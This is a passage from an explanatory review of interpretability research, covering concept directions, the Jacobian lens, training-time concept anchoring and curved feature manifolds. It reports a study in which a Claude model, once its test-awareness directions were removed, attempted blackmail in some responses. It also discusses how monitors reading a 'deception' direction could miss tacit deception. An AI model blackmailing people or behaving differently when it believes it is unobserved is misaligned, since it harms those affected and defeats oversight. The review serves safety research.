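The tests are harder when both ends share a source. Distinguishing anger from joy gave an AUROC of 0.77, and distinguishing positive from negative film reviews gave 0.88. The refusal classifier also reached 0.81 on JailbreakBench, a benchmark that supplied neither the classifier's training prompts nor the anchors. So the shared space transfers useful information about these concepts, though less reliably than the averages suggest.

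For steering, Kim and Han added the reconstructed direction to Mistral's activations at strengths from −5 to +5. For comparison, they also used a direction taken from Mistral's own labelled prompts and a random one:

| Measured on Mistral | Shared direction, −5 | Unsteered | Shared direction, +5 | Mistral's own direction, +5 | Random direction, +5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, WildJailbreak | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
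| Refusal, JailbreakBench | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| Refusal, XSTest | 0.54 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Positive sentiment | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.68 |
| Mathematics accuracy | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

Their headline figure, a shift of +0.46 on XSTest, is the difference between steering at −5 and at +5. Compared with the unsteered model, adding the direction raised refusals by only 0.14. The rise on JailbreakBench was 0.32, but adding a random direction also raised refusals there by 0.14. The "refusal rate" is the share of answers that Llama Guard, a safety classifier, judged safe, so a rambling but harmless answer would count as a refusal.

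The mathematics row suggests that such answers are a real possibility. At strength 5, every direction, including the random one, ruined Mistral's arithmetic, so this much steering damages the model regardless of what the direction represents. The shared direction still changed refusals more than the random one on all three benchmarks, which is fair evidence that it carries something specific from the other families.

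### Whether "resembles prompt 17" means anything

Suppose prompt 17 is a word problem about children sharing apples, and a text scores 0.6 on that coordinate. The text may involve arithmetic, be about children, be short, or end with a question. The anchor is readable and the cosine is exact, but the cosine doesn't show how the two texts are alike.

Other coordinates can narrow this down. If the text also has high readings on the other 39 mathematics prompts in the set, arithmetic is the likely reason. But that conclusion requires someone to group the prompts by subject, which adds the usual human labels.

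A reference point could instead come with a label. In *Atlas-Alignment*, Puri, Berend and colleagues (2025) used the features of a Gemma Scope sparse autoencoder, with their automatically written descriptions, as a "Concept Atlas". They ran the same 500,000 passages through the autoencoder's model and a new model, recorded every feature's strongest activation on each passage, and fitted a map between the two sets of activations. The best of five fitting methods allowed only rotations and reflections, which is consistent with what Moschella and colleagues assumed.

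A user can then pick an atlas feature and search the new model for its counterpart. The feature for chess terms led to a unit in a Llama model that responded to chess moves. The feature for dreams led to one that responded to a hallucination brought on by tiredness, a related but different concept. The search requires no labelled data or autoencoder for the new model, but any mistake in the atlas's labels carries over to it.

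### From the logit lens to the Jacobian lens

A language model's vocabulary provides a large set of reference points with readable names. The model scores possible next tokens using one vector per token, and these vectors form the rows of the unembedding matrix W_U. The logit lens applies this matrix to an activation from an earlier layer, as if the model stopped there, and lists the highest-scoring tokens. It needs no training, word lists or contrasting texts. But it assumes that every layer uses the same coordinates as the final one, and in earlier layers the list often consists of meaningless fragments.

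Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study from Anthropic, correct for the change of coordinates. They start from what a small change to the activation does to the output. If we change the activation h at layer ℓ and position t by a small amount δ, the final vector at position t′ changes by approximately

(∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t) δ

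The term in brackets is the Jacobian, the matrix of how much each entry of the final vector changes per unit change in each entry of h. Multiplying the result by W_U gives the change in every token's score.

This change depends on the text. Moving an activation towards "spider" may raise the score of "eight" in a question about legs but not in a poem about cobwebs. To find what holds in general, Gurnee and colleagues average the Jacobian over 1,000 texts, all positions t in them, and the same or later positions t′:

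J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

Suppose raising the first entry of h by 1 adds 1 to the score for "spider" in every text, while raising the second entry by 1 adds 0.9 in half of the texts and subtracts 0.9 in the other half. Averaging over the texts gives (1, 0), which keeps the consistent effect and drops the one that depends on context.

The Jacobian lens then scores the tokens for an activation with

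lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓh))

where norm is the model's usual rescaling before its last step. Each row of W_UJ_ℓ is one token's direction at layer ℓ. Replacing J_ℓ with the identity matrix, which changes nothing, gives the logit lens.

Moving an activation slightly along a token's direction makes the model more likely, on average, to produce that token now or later. This gives the direction an exact meaning that doesn't depend on an analyst's choice of words. The choice of texts for the average seems to matter little, since ten were enough to beat the logit lens.

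The two lenses agree in the last few layers and differ before that. On one question whose answer was "red", the Jacobian lens listed "color", then "Mars", then "red" from earlier to later layers. The logit lens listed "Mars" and "red" in the later layers but fragments such as "vah" and "valea" in the earlier ones. Gurnee and colleagues also built six sets of prompts in which the model must work out a known intermediate idea that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The Jacobian lens recovered this idea more reliably than the logit lens in all six sets, though the difference was modest in two.

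It also did better than the tuned lens, which trains a separate map for each layer to predict the model's final output. The tuned lens tended to miss the intermediate steps and list the eventual answer instead, showing "red" long before the model had reached that answer.

### The J-space

Like an SAE's dictionary, the set of token directions is larger than the number of dimensions, so without a limit on how many are used, they can reproduce almost any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of weighted sums of a few token directions, usually at most 25, with no negative weights. For example, with three token directions in a plane and a limit of one, the J-space is three rays from the origin, even though the three vectors span the whole plane.

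Only a small part of an activation lies in the J-space. In the middle layers, about 25 token directions are active above chance at a time. Together they explain at most 10% of the variation in activations, after subtracting what the same number of random directions would explain. Most of what a model represents, including much of its grammar and bookkeeping, lies outside the J-space.

To test whether this small part matters, Gurnee and colleagues swapped one token for another inside the model. With V holding the two tokens' directions as columns and V⁺ its pseudoinverse, the activation's coordinates on the two directions are c = V⁺h. They exchanged the two coordinates and left everything at right angles to both directions unchanged:

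h′ = h + V(swap(c) − c)

Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 normally answers 8. Swapping "spider" for "ant" in the model's activations changed the answer to 6. This change to a fact about ants is better evidence than making a model say "ant" by adding the "ant" direction, which the definition of the lens almost guarantees. The swap also took effect in earlier layers than directly swapping "8" for "6", so the effect probably didn't come just from the "ant" direction containing some of the "6" direction.

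Across 50 questions of this kind, the swap produced the intended answer 70% of the time for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5. Gurnee and colleagues got weaker results in a more general test, where they swapped one item for another, such as France for China, under 16 questions about its capital, its language and so on. The swap produced the intended answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for number words.

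They also compared the J-space with the rest of the activation, using directions found without the lens. For each intermediate idea, they took the average activation on prompts that implied it and subtracted the average over all such ideas. They split the resulting vector into a J-space part, with about 10–15% of its variance, and a remainder. Swapping the J-space parts changed the answer as intended in 61% of 90 questions, and swapping the remainders did so in 28%. When they kept the relevant J-space coordinates at their original values, swapping the remainders worked only 6% of the time. A difference in means may thus consist mostly of components that have little effect on the answer.

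Removing the ten strongest token directions at every position produced a similar split between tasks. Gurnee and colleagues kept the directions for tokens the model was about to produce, so that the removal would not simply prevent it from answering. Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on two-step questions fell to near zero when they removed the directions over the widest range of layers, and its translations and sonnets became worse than those of unmodified Haiku 4.5. Its scores on multiple-choice exams and sentiment classification barely changed.

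Anthropic ran these tests on its own Claude models. The company has released code for the lens, and a public site provides readings for open models, so other researchers can check whether the results hold for those models.

### One token for each concept

With the lens, the analyst no longer chooses the anchors but still has to interpret the tokens. When Sonnet 4.5 read about an affair that it could use for blackmail, the lens listed "black" among the tokens. Someone who read it as a concept's name would think of the colour. After a model had read only the word "shark" in a list, the lens also showed "whale", "submarine" and "ocean". In a longer list of animals, it showed nearly the whole family of animal words, including ones the model had not reached yet. A high reading on "whale" may therefore mean "sea creatures" or just "animals".

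A token can also appear in the lens without affecting the task at hand. The lens showed "Spanish" while Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage. Swapping it for "French" made the model identify the language as French and name Victor Hugo as a famous author in it. But when asked to continue the passage, the model still wrote fluent Spanish.

A missing token also doesn't show that the model lacks the information. Sonnet 4.5 broke lines at about the right width, which requires tracking their length, but numbers appeared in the lens only when the question required the model to report or use the count. A monitor that checks for certain tokens could miss a harmful habit that the model carries out as automatically as it breaks lines. It could also miss one in the first third of the layers, where the readings are mostly noise.

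Although the lens takes its directions from the model's vocabulary, researchers who want to act on its readings still have to choose which directions represent a concept. In the blackmail scenario the lens also showed "fake" and "fictional", so Gurnee and colleagues compiled a list of tokens that they judged to express awareness of being tested, and removed the corresponding directions. The share of responses in which the model called the scenario a test fell from 71% to 3%, and attempted blackmail rose from 0 to 13 of 180 responses.

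The vocabulary also has no single token for many ideas. "Prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in text the model reads, appears in the lens as the separate tokens "prompt" and "injection", which a reader has to combine. The lens doesn't show how tokens are related, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" could belong to one thought or to three. Gurnee and colleagues have begun to derive directions for whole phrases, which would let a developer look for "reward hacking" directly. But the developer would have to choose the phrase and check that its direction detects the behaviour and not just discussion of it.

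## Fixing concepts to chosen directions during training

To monitor a trained model for reward hacking, a developer first has to find a direction that represents it, and cannot be sure that this direction is the only one. The developer can instead choose a direction in advance and train the model to represent the concept along it. The developer then knows which part of the activation to read, suppress or delete.

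Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, give two further reasons for fixing concepts early. Networks become harder to reshape as training goes on, so a poor arrangement may be difficult to correct later. The concepts that matter for safety are also probably a small fraction of what a large model represents, so fixing a few of them should leave the rest free to develop as usual. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, add that two models can predict equally well but work differently inside, so an explanation found in one may not hold for the other. Choosing the concepts in advance ensures that both models have the same ones, but not that they represent them with the same vectors.

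### Concept bottlenecks and concept whitening

Koh and colleagues introduced concept bottleneck models in 2020. These models first predict a set of named concepts and then predict the answer from those concepts alone. For example, a model might predict a bird's wing colour and beak shape, and then its species. If it gets the wing colour wrong, a person can correct that entry and see how the answer changes. The original design needed concept labels for every training example. Margeloiu and colleagues found in 2021 that even with these labels, the concepts may not correspond to meaningful features of the input, so their names could mislead.

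Chen, Bei and Rudin's concept whitening (2020) replaces a normalisation layer in an image network with one that removes the correlations between axes and then rotates them, so that examples of each chosen concept line up with that concept's own axis. The network's answer doesn't have to depend only on the named concepts.

Later bottlenecks need fewer labels or none. *ANYBOTTLE* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) starts from the entries of a sparse autoencoder. It repeatedly adds the entry that best explains where the bottleneck still disagrees with an ordinary classifier, then names the selected entries. The resulting bottleneck is small enough for a person to check every name, but no one chooses its concepts in advance.

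### Sparse Concept Anchoring

Fraser and Wielopolski still choose the concept directions in advance, and their method needs few labels. They tested it on colours, using an autoencoder that turns a colour's red, green and blue values into a vector z of four or five numbers and rebuilds the colour from z. Training minimises the error in the rebuilt colour plus several penalties.

The network first divides each vector by its length:

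ẑ = z / ‖z‖

Every activation then lies on a sphere, so only its direction carries information, and the dot product of two activations is their cosine.

The separation penalty keeps activations from bunching together. It raises the cosine between each pair of examples in a batch to the 100th power and averages the results. A pair with a cosine of 0.99 contributes 0.37, but a pair with a cosine of 0.9 contributes only 0.00003, so the penalty affects almost only near-duplicates.

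The anchor penalty pulls labelled examples of red towards a chosen direction v, here the first axis:

anchor penalty = 1 − ẑ · v, with v = (1, 0, 0, 0)

An activation at (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0) has a penalty of 0.4, which falls to zero as the activation turns towards v.

Some concepts, such as hue, need more than one direction. For these, a subspace penalty adds up the squares of an activation's coordinates outside a chosen set of axes. If the set contains the first two axes, an activation at (0.6, 0.64, 0.48, 0) has a penalty of 0.48², or about 0.23. In some runs, Fraser and Wielopolski used this penalty to confine vibrant colours to two axes, and the colours formed a wheel.

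The labels were deliberately sparse and noisy. Pure red received its label 8% of the times it appeared, and similar colours received it less often. On average, 83 of the 96,064 training examples had the label, or about 0.09%. The supervision was less sparse than this percentage suggests, because the examples came from a grid of 512 colours. Each colour appeared about 188 times, so pure red alone must have received about 15 labels. The percentage is also low partly because few colours are red.

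Fraser and Wielopolski varied the penalty strengths during training on schedules they had tuned by hand. They found no fixed strengths that worked well.

### Suppressing and deleting red

Once red has a known direction, there are two ways to remove it. Suppression leaves the network's weights alone and subtracts the red component from each activation:

ẑ′ = ẑ − (ẑ · v)v

Fraser and Wielopolski applied this only to activations on the red side of the axis. Deletion permanently sets to zero the weights that write to or read from the first coordinate. The table gives the resulting increase in mean squared error, where each colour value runs from 0 to 1.

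| Colour | Suppression, anchor only | Deletion, anchor only | Deletion, reserved axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Cyan | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.00 |
| Lime, purple, black, grey, white | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Replacing red with middle grey would give an error of 0.25, and replacing it with a random colour would give 0.33 on average, so both methods removed about as much as they could.

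Deleting red's axis also ruined cyan, the opposite of red, because the network had put cyan at the other end. The anchor fixed red's position but did not keep other colors off the axis. Fraser and Wielopolski therefore trained a second kind of network with five dimensions and two extra penalties, which pushed every example away from the first axis and from the direction opposite red. These penalties were strong early in training, to clear the axis, and the anchor took over later. Deleting the axis then left cyan intact.

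The table shows the most selective networks that Fraser and Wielopolski found among 60 training runs for each design, so its results are not typical. They measured selectivity by how closely the error followed a colour's similarity to red, where 1 is a perfect fit. Selectivity averaged 0.95 (standard deviation 0.02) for suppression and 0.86 (standard deviation 0.15) for deleting the reserved axis, so deletion worked much less consistently. Colours close to red also had higher error, which grew roughly with the square of their similarity to red under suppression and with the cube under deletion.

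### How far colours are from language

The task is easier in the small autoencoder than it would be in a language model. A sphere in four dimensions has three degrees of freedom, just enough to store three colour values, which leaves little room for a second copy of red. A language model has thousands of dimensions, so it could represent "deception" in several places despite the anchor.

The autoencoder also has to pass everything through the anchored vector. In a transformer, the residual stream carries information past each layer, so a concept could bypass the place where the developer anchored it. Fraser and Wielopolski leave this open, along with which layers to constrain and how many anchors a model can take before they interfere with one another or with its performance. They warn that language may need a larger share of labelled examples, because its concepts can form more complicated,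 higher-dimensional shapes than colours do. Labels for language are also more subjective. As a first attempt, they suggest labelling whole passages automatically or from information about their source, then applying a weak penalty to every token in them. Models the size of GPT-2 are a longer-term target.

### The concept module in Steerling-8B

Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs built named concepts into a language model, Steerling-8B, from the start. The model has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 1.35 trillion tokens. It is a diffusion model that fills in masked tokens in blocks of 64 instead of writing strictly from left to right.

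People could not have labelled that much text, so Madsen and colleagues had a language model tag 44 million short passages. They then merged the tags into more than 33,000 concepts and trained a smaller model to label the rest. The anchors therefore come mostly from other models. To check the names, the team showed people words characteristic of a concept and asked them to rate possible names from 1 to 5. The automatic names averaged 3.98, names written by other people 3.50, and the closest wrong names 2.72. These ratings are evidence that the names in the sample fit their concepts, but not that individual passages were labelled correctly.

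The concept module sits between the transformer's last layer and its output. It splits the activation h into three parts:

h = Σ kᵢKᵢ + Σ uⱼUⱼ + ε

Each named concept has a learned vector Kᵢ and an activation kᵢ between 0 and 1. There are about three times as many unnamed concepts, with vectors Uⱼ and activations uⱼ. The residual ε is whatever remains. In the later stages of training, the module used only the 32 strongest named concepts and the 128 strongest unnamed ones at each position.

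The output layer scores each possible token y by a dot product with its vector W_y, so the score splits in the same way:

score(y) = Σ kᵢ(Kᵢ · W_y) + Σ uⱼ(Uⱼ · W_y) + ε · W_y

If "sailing" has an activation of 0.8 and its vector has a dot product of 2.5 with the vector for "boat", then "sailing" adds 0.8 × 2.5 = 2.0 to the score for "boat". Setting its activation to zero, with everything else fixed, lowers the score by exactly 2.0.

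This exactness is weaker evidence than it seems because ε is defined as the remainder, so the sum would be exact even if every concept vector were random. The linear formula also covers only the last step, since computing the 0.8 involves the whole transformer. Madsen and colleagues accept this limit and do not claim the rest of the model is understandable.

Training is supposed to make the split meaningful. The labels apply to whole passages, so the module combines a concept's activations across tokens into the probability that the concept appears at least once. For two tokens with activations of 0.5 and 0.2, this probability is 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6, and training pushes it towards the passage's label. Another penalty trains the unnamed concepts to reconstruct what the labelled ones leave out. Madsen and colleagues also randomly drop the residual during training to keep the output layer from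 relying on it too heavily.

### Cost and coverage

The module accounts for about 4% of Steerling-8B's parameters. To measure how much it reduces performance, Madsen and colleagues trained smaller models with and without it, across a thousandfold range of compute. They report a small reduction that stays constant across scales. The results for the smallest models are hard to interpret, though, because the module made up about 89% of the parameters at the 10-million-parameter size.

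On seven benchmarks, Steerling-8B averaged 51.6%, compared with 57.8% for six open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. It is unclear how much of this gap is due to the module, because the models also differ in their data and training. Madsen and colleagues attribute some of Steerling-8B's early weaknesses to masking too much of the text and to a shortage of mathematics and code. The cleanest comparison would be with an otherwise identical 8-billion-parameter model without the module.

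Madsen and colleagues also report that, before instruction tuning, 87.6% of the prediction passes through concepts. This figure includes both named and unnamed concepts, so the share for named concepts is lower, and could be much lower. The calculation also ignores signs. If the named concepts add 3 to a token's score, the unnamed ones subtract 3 and the residual adds 1, the calculation credits concepts with 6/7 of the prediction, even though their contributions cancel and the final score of 1 equals the residual's contribution. Removing the residual would raise the figure to 100%, but doing so in a smaller trial hurt performance enough that they kept the residual.

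### Leakage, drift and unlisted concepts

Leakage occurs when a named concept's activation carries information that its name doesn't cover. For example, the activation for "sports" might be 0.9 in passages about men and 0.7 in passages about women. The name fits both, but the output layer can use the difference to choose between "he" and "she".

Madsen and colleagues' main defence is to replace the predicted activations with the labelled ones during part of training. Both kinds of passage then have an activation of 1, so the difference disappears. But the team phased this out by the end of the second stage, because labels are not available when people use the model. The concept penalty still applied, but it only requires the module to detect sports somewhere in the passage, so it does not rule out small differences like this one.

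Penalising correlation between the named and unnamed parts keeps the unnamed concepts from duplicating the named ones. It cannot remove unrelated information that has leaked into a named concept, because it adjusts only the unnamed side. If the "sports" concept already encodes gender information, the penalty discourages the unnamed concepts from encoding it too, and the measured separation may improve even though the leakage remains.

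A concept's meaning can also drift without leakage. If most sports passages in the training data are about men, training may cause the vector for "sports" to raise the score for "he", even when every activation is a correct 0 or 1. Suppressing "sports" would then also change which pronouns the model predicts.

To check for drift, Madsen and colleagues listed the tokens that each concept's vector raises most and had a language model rate how well they matched the concept's name. The average rating was 3.73 out of 5 after the first stage of training and 3.77 after the second. The first score is better evidence because the second stage included phases that directly rewarded words characteristic of a concept. Neither score rules out the pronoun problem, because a vector that mainly raises "league" and "striker" would score well even if it also raised "he".

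Madsen and colleagues added those phases because some named directions had not worked as intended. Near the end of the first stage, roughly a third of concepts, typically the rarer ones, stayed inactive however strongly the researchers added the concepts' vectors to the activations. The team attributes this to the model never having encountered such additions in training. The original training also didn't require the part of the module that detects a concept to agree with the separate vector that expresses it, a division similar to that between the filters and patterns discussed earlier. Steering improved after the extra phases.

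The designers included the unnamed concepts and the residual so that the model could represent ideas nobody listed, but a developer still has to discover what each one means, as with a sparse autoencoder. If the model represents a new form of deception in these unnamed parts, the named concept "deception" could stay inactive. A list of 33,000 names is also too long for people to check, which is one reason Stammer and colleagues prefer a few dozen. They warn that even an accurately named concept can track a coincidence in the data, so a person should compare the names with what is known about the task.

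### Testing whether the meaning holds

A convincing test would separate the concept from whatever usually accompanies it. For "sports", a researcher could write pairs of match reports that differ only in the players' gender. The activation should be the same for both, and raising or lowering it should change how much the model writes about sport without changing its choice of pronouns. None of Madsen and colleagues' four interpretability metrics tests this. The colour experiments come closer, because they measured how removing red affected every other colour.

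To measure leakage directly, the researcher could train one classifier to predict gender from the concept labels and another to predict it from the module's activations. If the labels gave 60% accuracy and the activations 85%, the activations would contain information about gender that the labels do not. Some of that information might be legitimate, such as how prominent sport is in a passage, so the researcher would still need the matched reports to interpret the gap.

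If the developer also claims that the concept exists only on its assigned axis, the researcher should delete the axis, train a new probe on the remaining activations, and measure how quickly the behaviour returns with a little further training. Fraser and Wielopolski acknowledge that deletion may leave traces that help an attacker recover the concept.

Another useful check would be to train a small model with the same concept names but randomly shuffled labels, much as Hewitt and Liang used random categories to check probes. This model's scores would still split exactly into concepts and a residual, and its unnamed concepts could still give it high coverage. A test is evidence that an axis has kept its meaning only if the shuffled model fails it. Developers would need to repeat these tests after fine-tuning, which can change both the activations and the vectors.

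## The case that many concepts are not single directions

Tying a concept to an axis, whether with two opposite words or during training, assumes that the concept fits on a line, but some concepts do not. When Fraser and Wielopolski let vibrant colours vary along two axes, the colours formed a wheel, which has no opposite ends for a person to name.

Critics of the view that concepts are single directions argue that a model needs several dimensions for some concepts, and experiments support this well. They also argue that a model may handle some concepts without explicitly representing them at all, but the support for this second claim is mostly theoretical argument.

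### Smith's argument

Smith makes the second claim in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*. Smith criticizes a plan to make models safe by cataloguing all their features and checking each one. The plan works only if everything important in a model has its own direction and a person can understand each direction separately. Smith, who was working on sparse autoencoders at Google DeepMind, does not attack them in the essay.

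Smith borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explicit and tacit representation. A spreadsheet represents a price explicitly, because one cell holds it. A system represents something tacitly if it behaves as though it had the information but no particular part holds it. If the chess program AlphaZero prefers one move to another because a long search found that it led to better positions, some number must record the choice, but there may be no vector for the reason. Some rules must also be tacit. A program that looked up a stored rule for how knights move would still need a way to apply that rule, and at some point its machinery must produce legal moves without consulting another rule.

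Goals may also be tacit. Many animals act in ways that help spread their genes without representing that aim. If a model similarly misled people through many small habits, without representing an aim to deceive, a monitor that reads a "deception" direction might not detect it.

A bigger dictionary would not solve this and could hide structure that a smaller one reveals. Suppose a model stores three colours and three shapes along six directions. A large enough sparse autoencoder could instead learn nine entries, one for each combination, such as "red triangle". Every entry would have an accurate label, but the dictionary would not show that colour and shape vary separately.

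Smith also doubts that a direction has one meaning throughout a model. In small Pythia models, some features tracked whether a noun was singular or plural in one task, but seemed to mean something narrower in the texts that activated them most.

These arguments show that tacit representation is possible, but not that it is common in language models. AlphaZero runs an explicit search, but Smith would be fairly surprised to find a literal search inside a language model. A commenter on the essay added that current methods cannot distinguish a model that lacks directions for some features from one whose directions people cannot interpret. Smith agreed that the hypothesis is hard to test in isolation. Explicit directions, where they exist, can still help a developer find examples of deception, but a catalogue of them is not enough to rule deception out.

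### Features that need more than one dimension

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) made the more modest claim precise in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. They call a group of coordinates reducible if rotating and shifting it can split it into two parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. For example, latitude and longitude could be independent, so a model could store them as two ordinary directions. Dog breeds exclude one another, so each breed could have its own direction.

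A circle does not split in either way. On a circle of radius 1, if the first coordinate is 1, the second must be 0, and if the first is 0, the second must be 1 or −1. The coordinates depend on each other however one rotates the circle.

Real activations meet such conditions only approximately, so Engels and colleagues scored 1,000 groups of similar dictionary entries from GPT-2 on how far each was from splitting into lower-dimensional features. The groups for weekdays, months and years of the twentieth century all ranked in the top 30, and each formed a circle in calendar order. Mistral 7B also had circles for weekdays and months. Engels and colleagues found few other shapes they could interpret, and could not say whether such features are rare or their method misses them.

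### Seven days on one axis

Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, about 51 degrees apart. An axis for tracking weekends might be the average of Saturday and Sunday minus the average of the five weekdays. The first row of the table gives each day's reading on that axis. The second row uses the axis that maximizes the smallest gap between any two readings.

| Axis | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
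|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekday–weekend | 0.22 | −0.62 | −1.00 | −0.62 | 0.22 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Best separation | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.00 | −0.78 | −0.97 | −0.43 | 0.43 |

The first axis detects weekends, but it gives the same reading to both days in each of three pairs. It also makes Wednesday the most typical weekday, only because Wednesday lies opposite the weekend on the circle. The second axis has no ties, but it puts Sunday between Tuesday and Wednesday, and it places Monday and Tuesday just 0.19 apart, compared with 0.87 on the circle. No other axis keeps its closest pair of days farther apart.

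Together, two perpendicular axes fully specify where a day of the week lies on the circle. Moving two days ahead is then simply a turn of about 103 degrees, whatever the starting day. On a single axis, the same step would raise the reading for some days and lower it for others.

### Whether models use the circle

Engels and colleagues tested whether models use the circle to compute answers. They gave models 49 questions such as which day is two days from Monday. Llama 3 8B answered 29 correctly and Mistral 7B answered 31. On 144 similar questions about months, they answered 143 and 125 correctly. The researchers then moved the starting day to another day's position on the circle and replaced the rest of its activation with the average over all the questions. In early layers, this shifted the output towards the new day's answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation did.

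Later layers must therefore get the starting day from this plane, but they might not add days by rotating within it. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) cites a recent analysis of Llama which found that the model uses base-10 addition for tasks involving cyclic concepts. GPT-2 also has a weekday circle, yet it answered only 8 of the 49 questions correctly, about as many as expected from random guessing.

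Gupta and colleagues also tested whether the points between days on the circle mean anything. Engels and colleagues had noticed that "very early" on a day moves its activation slightly towards the previous day, and "very late" moves it towards the next, as if the circle were continuous. In Llama-3.1-8B, clock times shifted the days this way, but by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Moving a day's activation halfway to its neighbour's changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. A change of the same size along a separate early-to-late direction moved the prediction by one to two hours.

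The activations did not fill the gaps between days when the prompt left the day uncertain, either. As a prompt changed from "always on Monday" to an even split between two days, the activations stayed near one day or the other and moved towards the centre of the circle. In ordinary web text, the preceding words shifted all seven days together. Once Gupta and colleagues subtracted this shared shift, the activations formed seven clusters. The clusters' typical spread was 0.23 of the circle's radius, more than the 0.19 gap on the best single axis, so readings on that axis would often confuse two days.

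The weekday circle thus looks more like seven separate categories arranged in a ring than a continuous circle. This may be because there are only seven weekdays, and Gupta and colleagues leave continuous concepts such as colour to later work.

### A count stored on a curve

The number of characters in a line of text can take many values. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, which Anthropic first published in October 2025, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts where to break lines of fixed width. The model receives tokens instead of letters, so it has to count the characters since the last line break.

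Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each value of this count from 1 to 150. The averages formed a twisting curve, and it took six dimensions to cover 95% of their variation. A linear probe still accounted for 98.5% of the variation in the count (R² = 0.985), so a probe's accuracy does not show that the model stores the count along a line.

Both results can be true at once, because an axis can be excellent for reading a concept and still steer the model to an activation it never produces itself. Suppose a model stores a count t at the point (t, t²). A linear probe succeeds because the first coordinate is exactly t. But adding 1 to the first coordinate of (1, 1) gives (2, 1), while the model stores a count of 2 at (2, 4).

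Representing 150 character counts along a straight line would require either very long vectors for high counts or gaps so small that neighbouring counts would be hard to distinguish. It would also make the count hard to compare with the width of the line of text. Attention compares vectors by dot products, and for single numbers a dot product is multiplication. A count of 45 in a 50-character line and a count of 30 in a 75-character line both give 2,250, although 5 characters remain in one case and 45 in the other. With a curve, an attention head can rotate the counts so that each one lines up with a slightly larger width. The dot product then peaks when the line is nearly full.

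Interventions support this account. Removing the six-dimensional subspace greatly worsened the model's predictions when the next token was a line break, and had little effect otherwise. The researchers also took a text whose last line had 42 characters so far and swapped in the average vectors for other character counts. Changing only the six dimensions was enough to affect whether the model broke the line before the word "aluminum".

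Gurnee and colleagues began with probes but made little progress, because they had trained the probes to predict quantities that the model does not represent cleanly. They found the count and this curve only after examining features from a learned dictionary.

### What sparse autoencoders do with curves

That dictionary split the count across ten entries, with one active from about 35 to 55 characters, another from about 45 to 65, and so on. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied how sparse autoencoders handle such curves in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* They use "manifold" for a curved, low-dimensional shape on which nearby points have similar meanings. They say an autoencoder captures a manifold if one group of entries can rebuild every point on it to within a chosen error. The group can have no more entries than the number of dimensions the manifold bends through.

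If a model represents the days of the week as points on a circle of radius 1 centred at (1, 1), an autoencoder can capture the circle with two entries, one along each axis, because strengths of 1 + cos θ and 1 + sin θ rebuild every point. The autoencoder might instead have seven entries, each active for a different day, which Bhalla and colleagues call shattering. It might also have twenty entries with overlapping ranges, several of them active for each day, which they call dilution.

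They first tested autoencoders on artificial mixtures of known shapes, including circles, spheres and helices. The autoencoders captured the shapes best when they could use about four entries at a time. They broke the shapes into fragments when they could use fewer, and diluted them when they could use more.

Researchers tested five kinds of autoencoder in Llama-3.1-8B on concepts such as years, colours and temperature. On average, rebuilding a manifold took many more entries than the manifold had dimensions, which indicates dilution. Some of the entries for years responded to the last digit, so they were active for one year in every ten, while others followed the decade. Someone who read the entries' labels one at a time would not learn that the years form a sequence.

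One remedy is to group the entries afterwards. Engels and colleagues had grouped entries that point in similar directions, but entries for different parts of a curve may point in different directions. Bhalla and colleagues instead grouped entries by when they are active, and also treated two entries as connected if they had a strong tendency not to be active at the same time. This separated the known concepts better, although the comparison used only three entries from each of three manifolds. It also found a group for measurement error in scientific texts, which nobody had listed in advance. Bhalla and colleagues consider the method a workaround, because entries that belong to several manifolds interfere with the grouping.

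Bhalla and colleagues also moved activations gradually from one value to another, such as from Wednesday to Thursday, and the output probabilities changed smoothly. This is weaker evidence for a continuous concept than it appears, because Gupta and colleagues found that the smoothness depended on the layer. Steering around the weekday circle near the end of the model changed the output smoothly, but steering at layer 2 changed it in steps.

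### Regions and hierarchies

Another approach gives up the idea that the same directions apply everywhere. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, divide the activations into regions and describe each one by its region's centre plus an offset:

x ≈ μₖ + Wₖz

Here μₖ is the centre of region k, the columns of Wₖ are ten directions that apply only in that region, and z gives the position along each. The researchers fitted up to 32,000 regions to the activations of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. One region covered films, and its directions separated genres. Another covered the word "National", and its directions separated the contexts in which it appeared. Emotions spanned several neighbouring regions.

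A region may have no axis of its own. Suppose texts about a concept cluster at (0, 0), and other texts cluster at (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Whichever axis one draws, some other cluster has a higher reading than the concept does. To steer, Shafran and colleagues move an activation part of the way towards a centre:

x′ = (1 − α)x + αμₖ

Activations on opposite sides of the centre then move in opposite directions, which adding a fixed vector cannot achieve.

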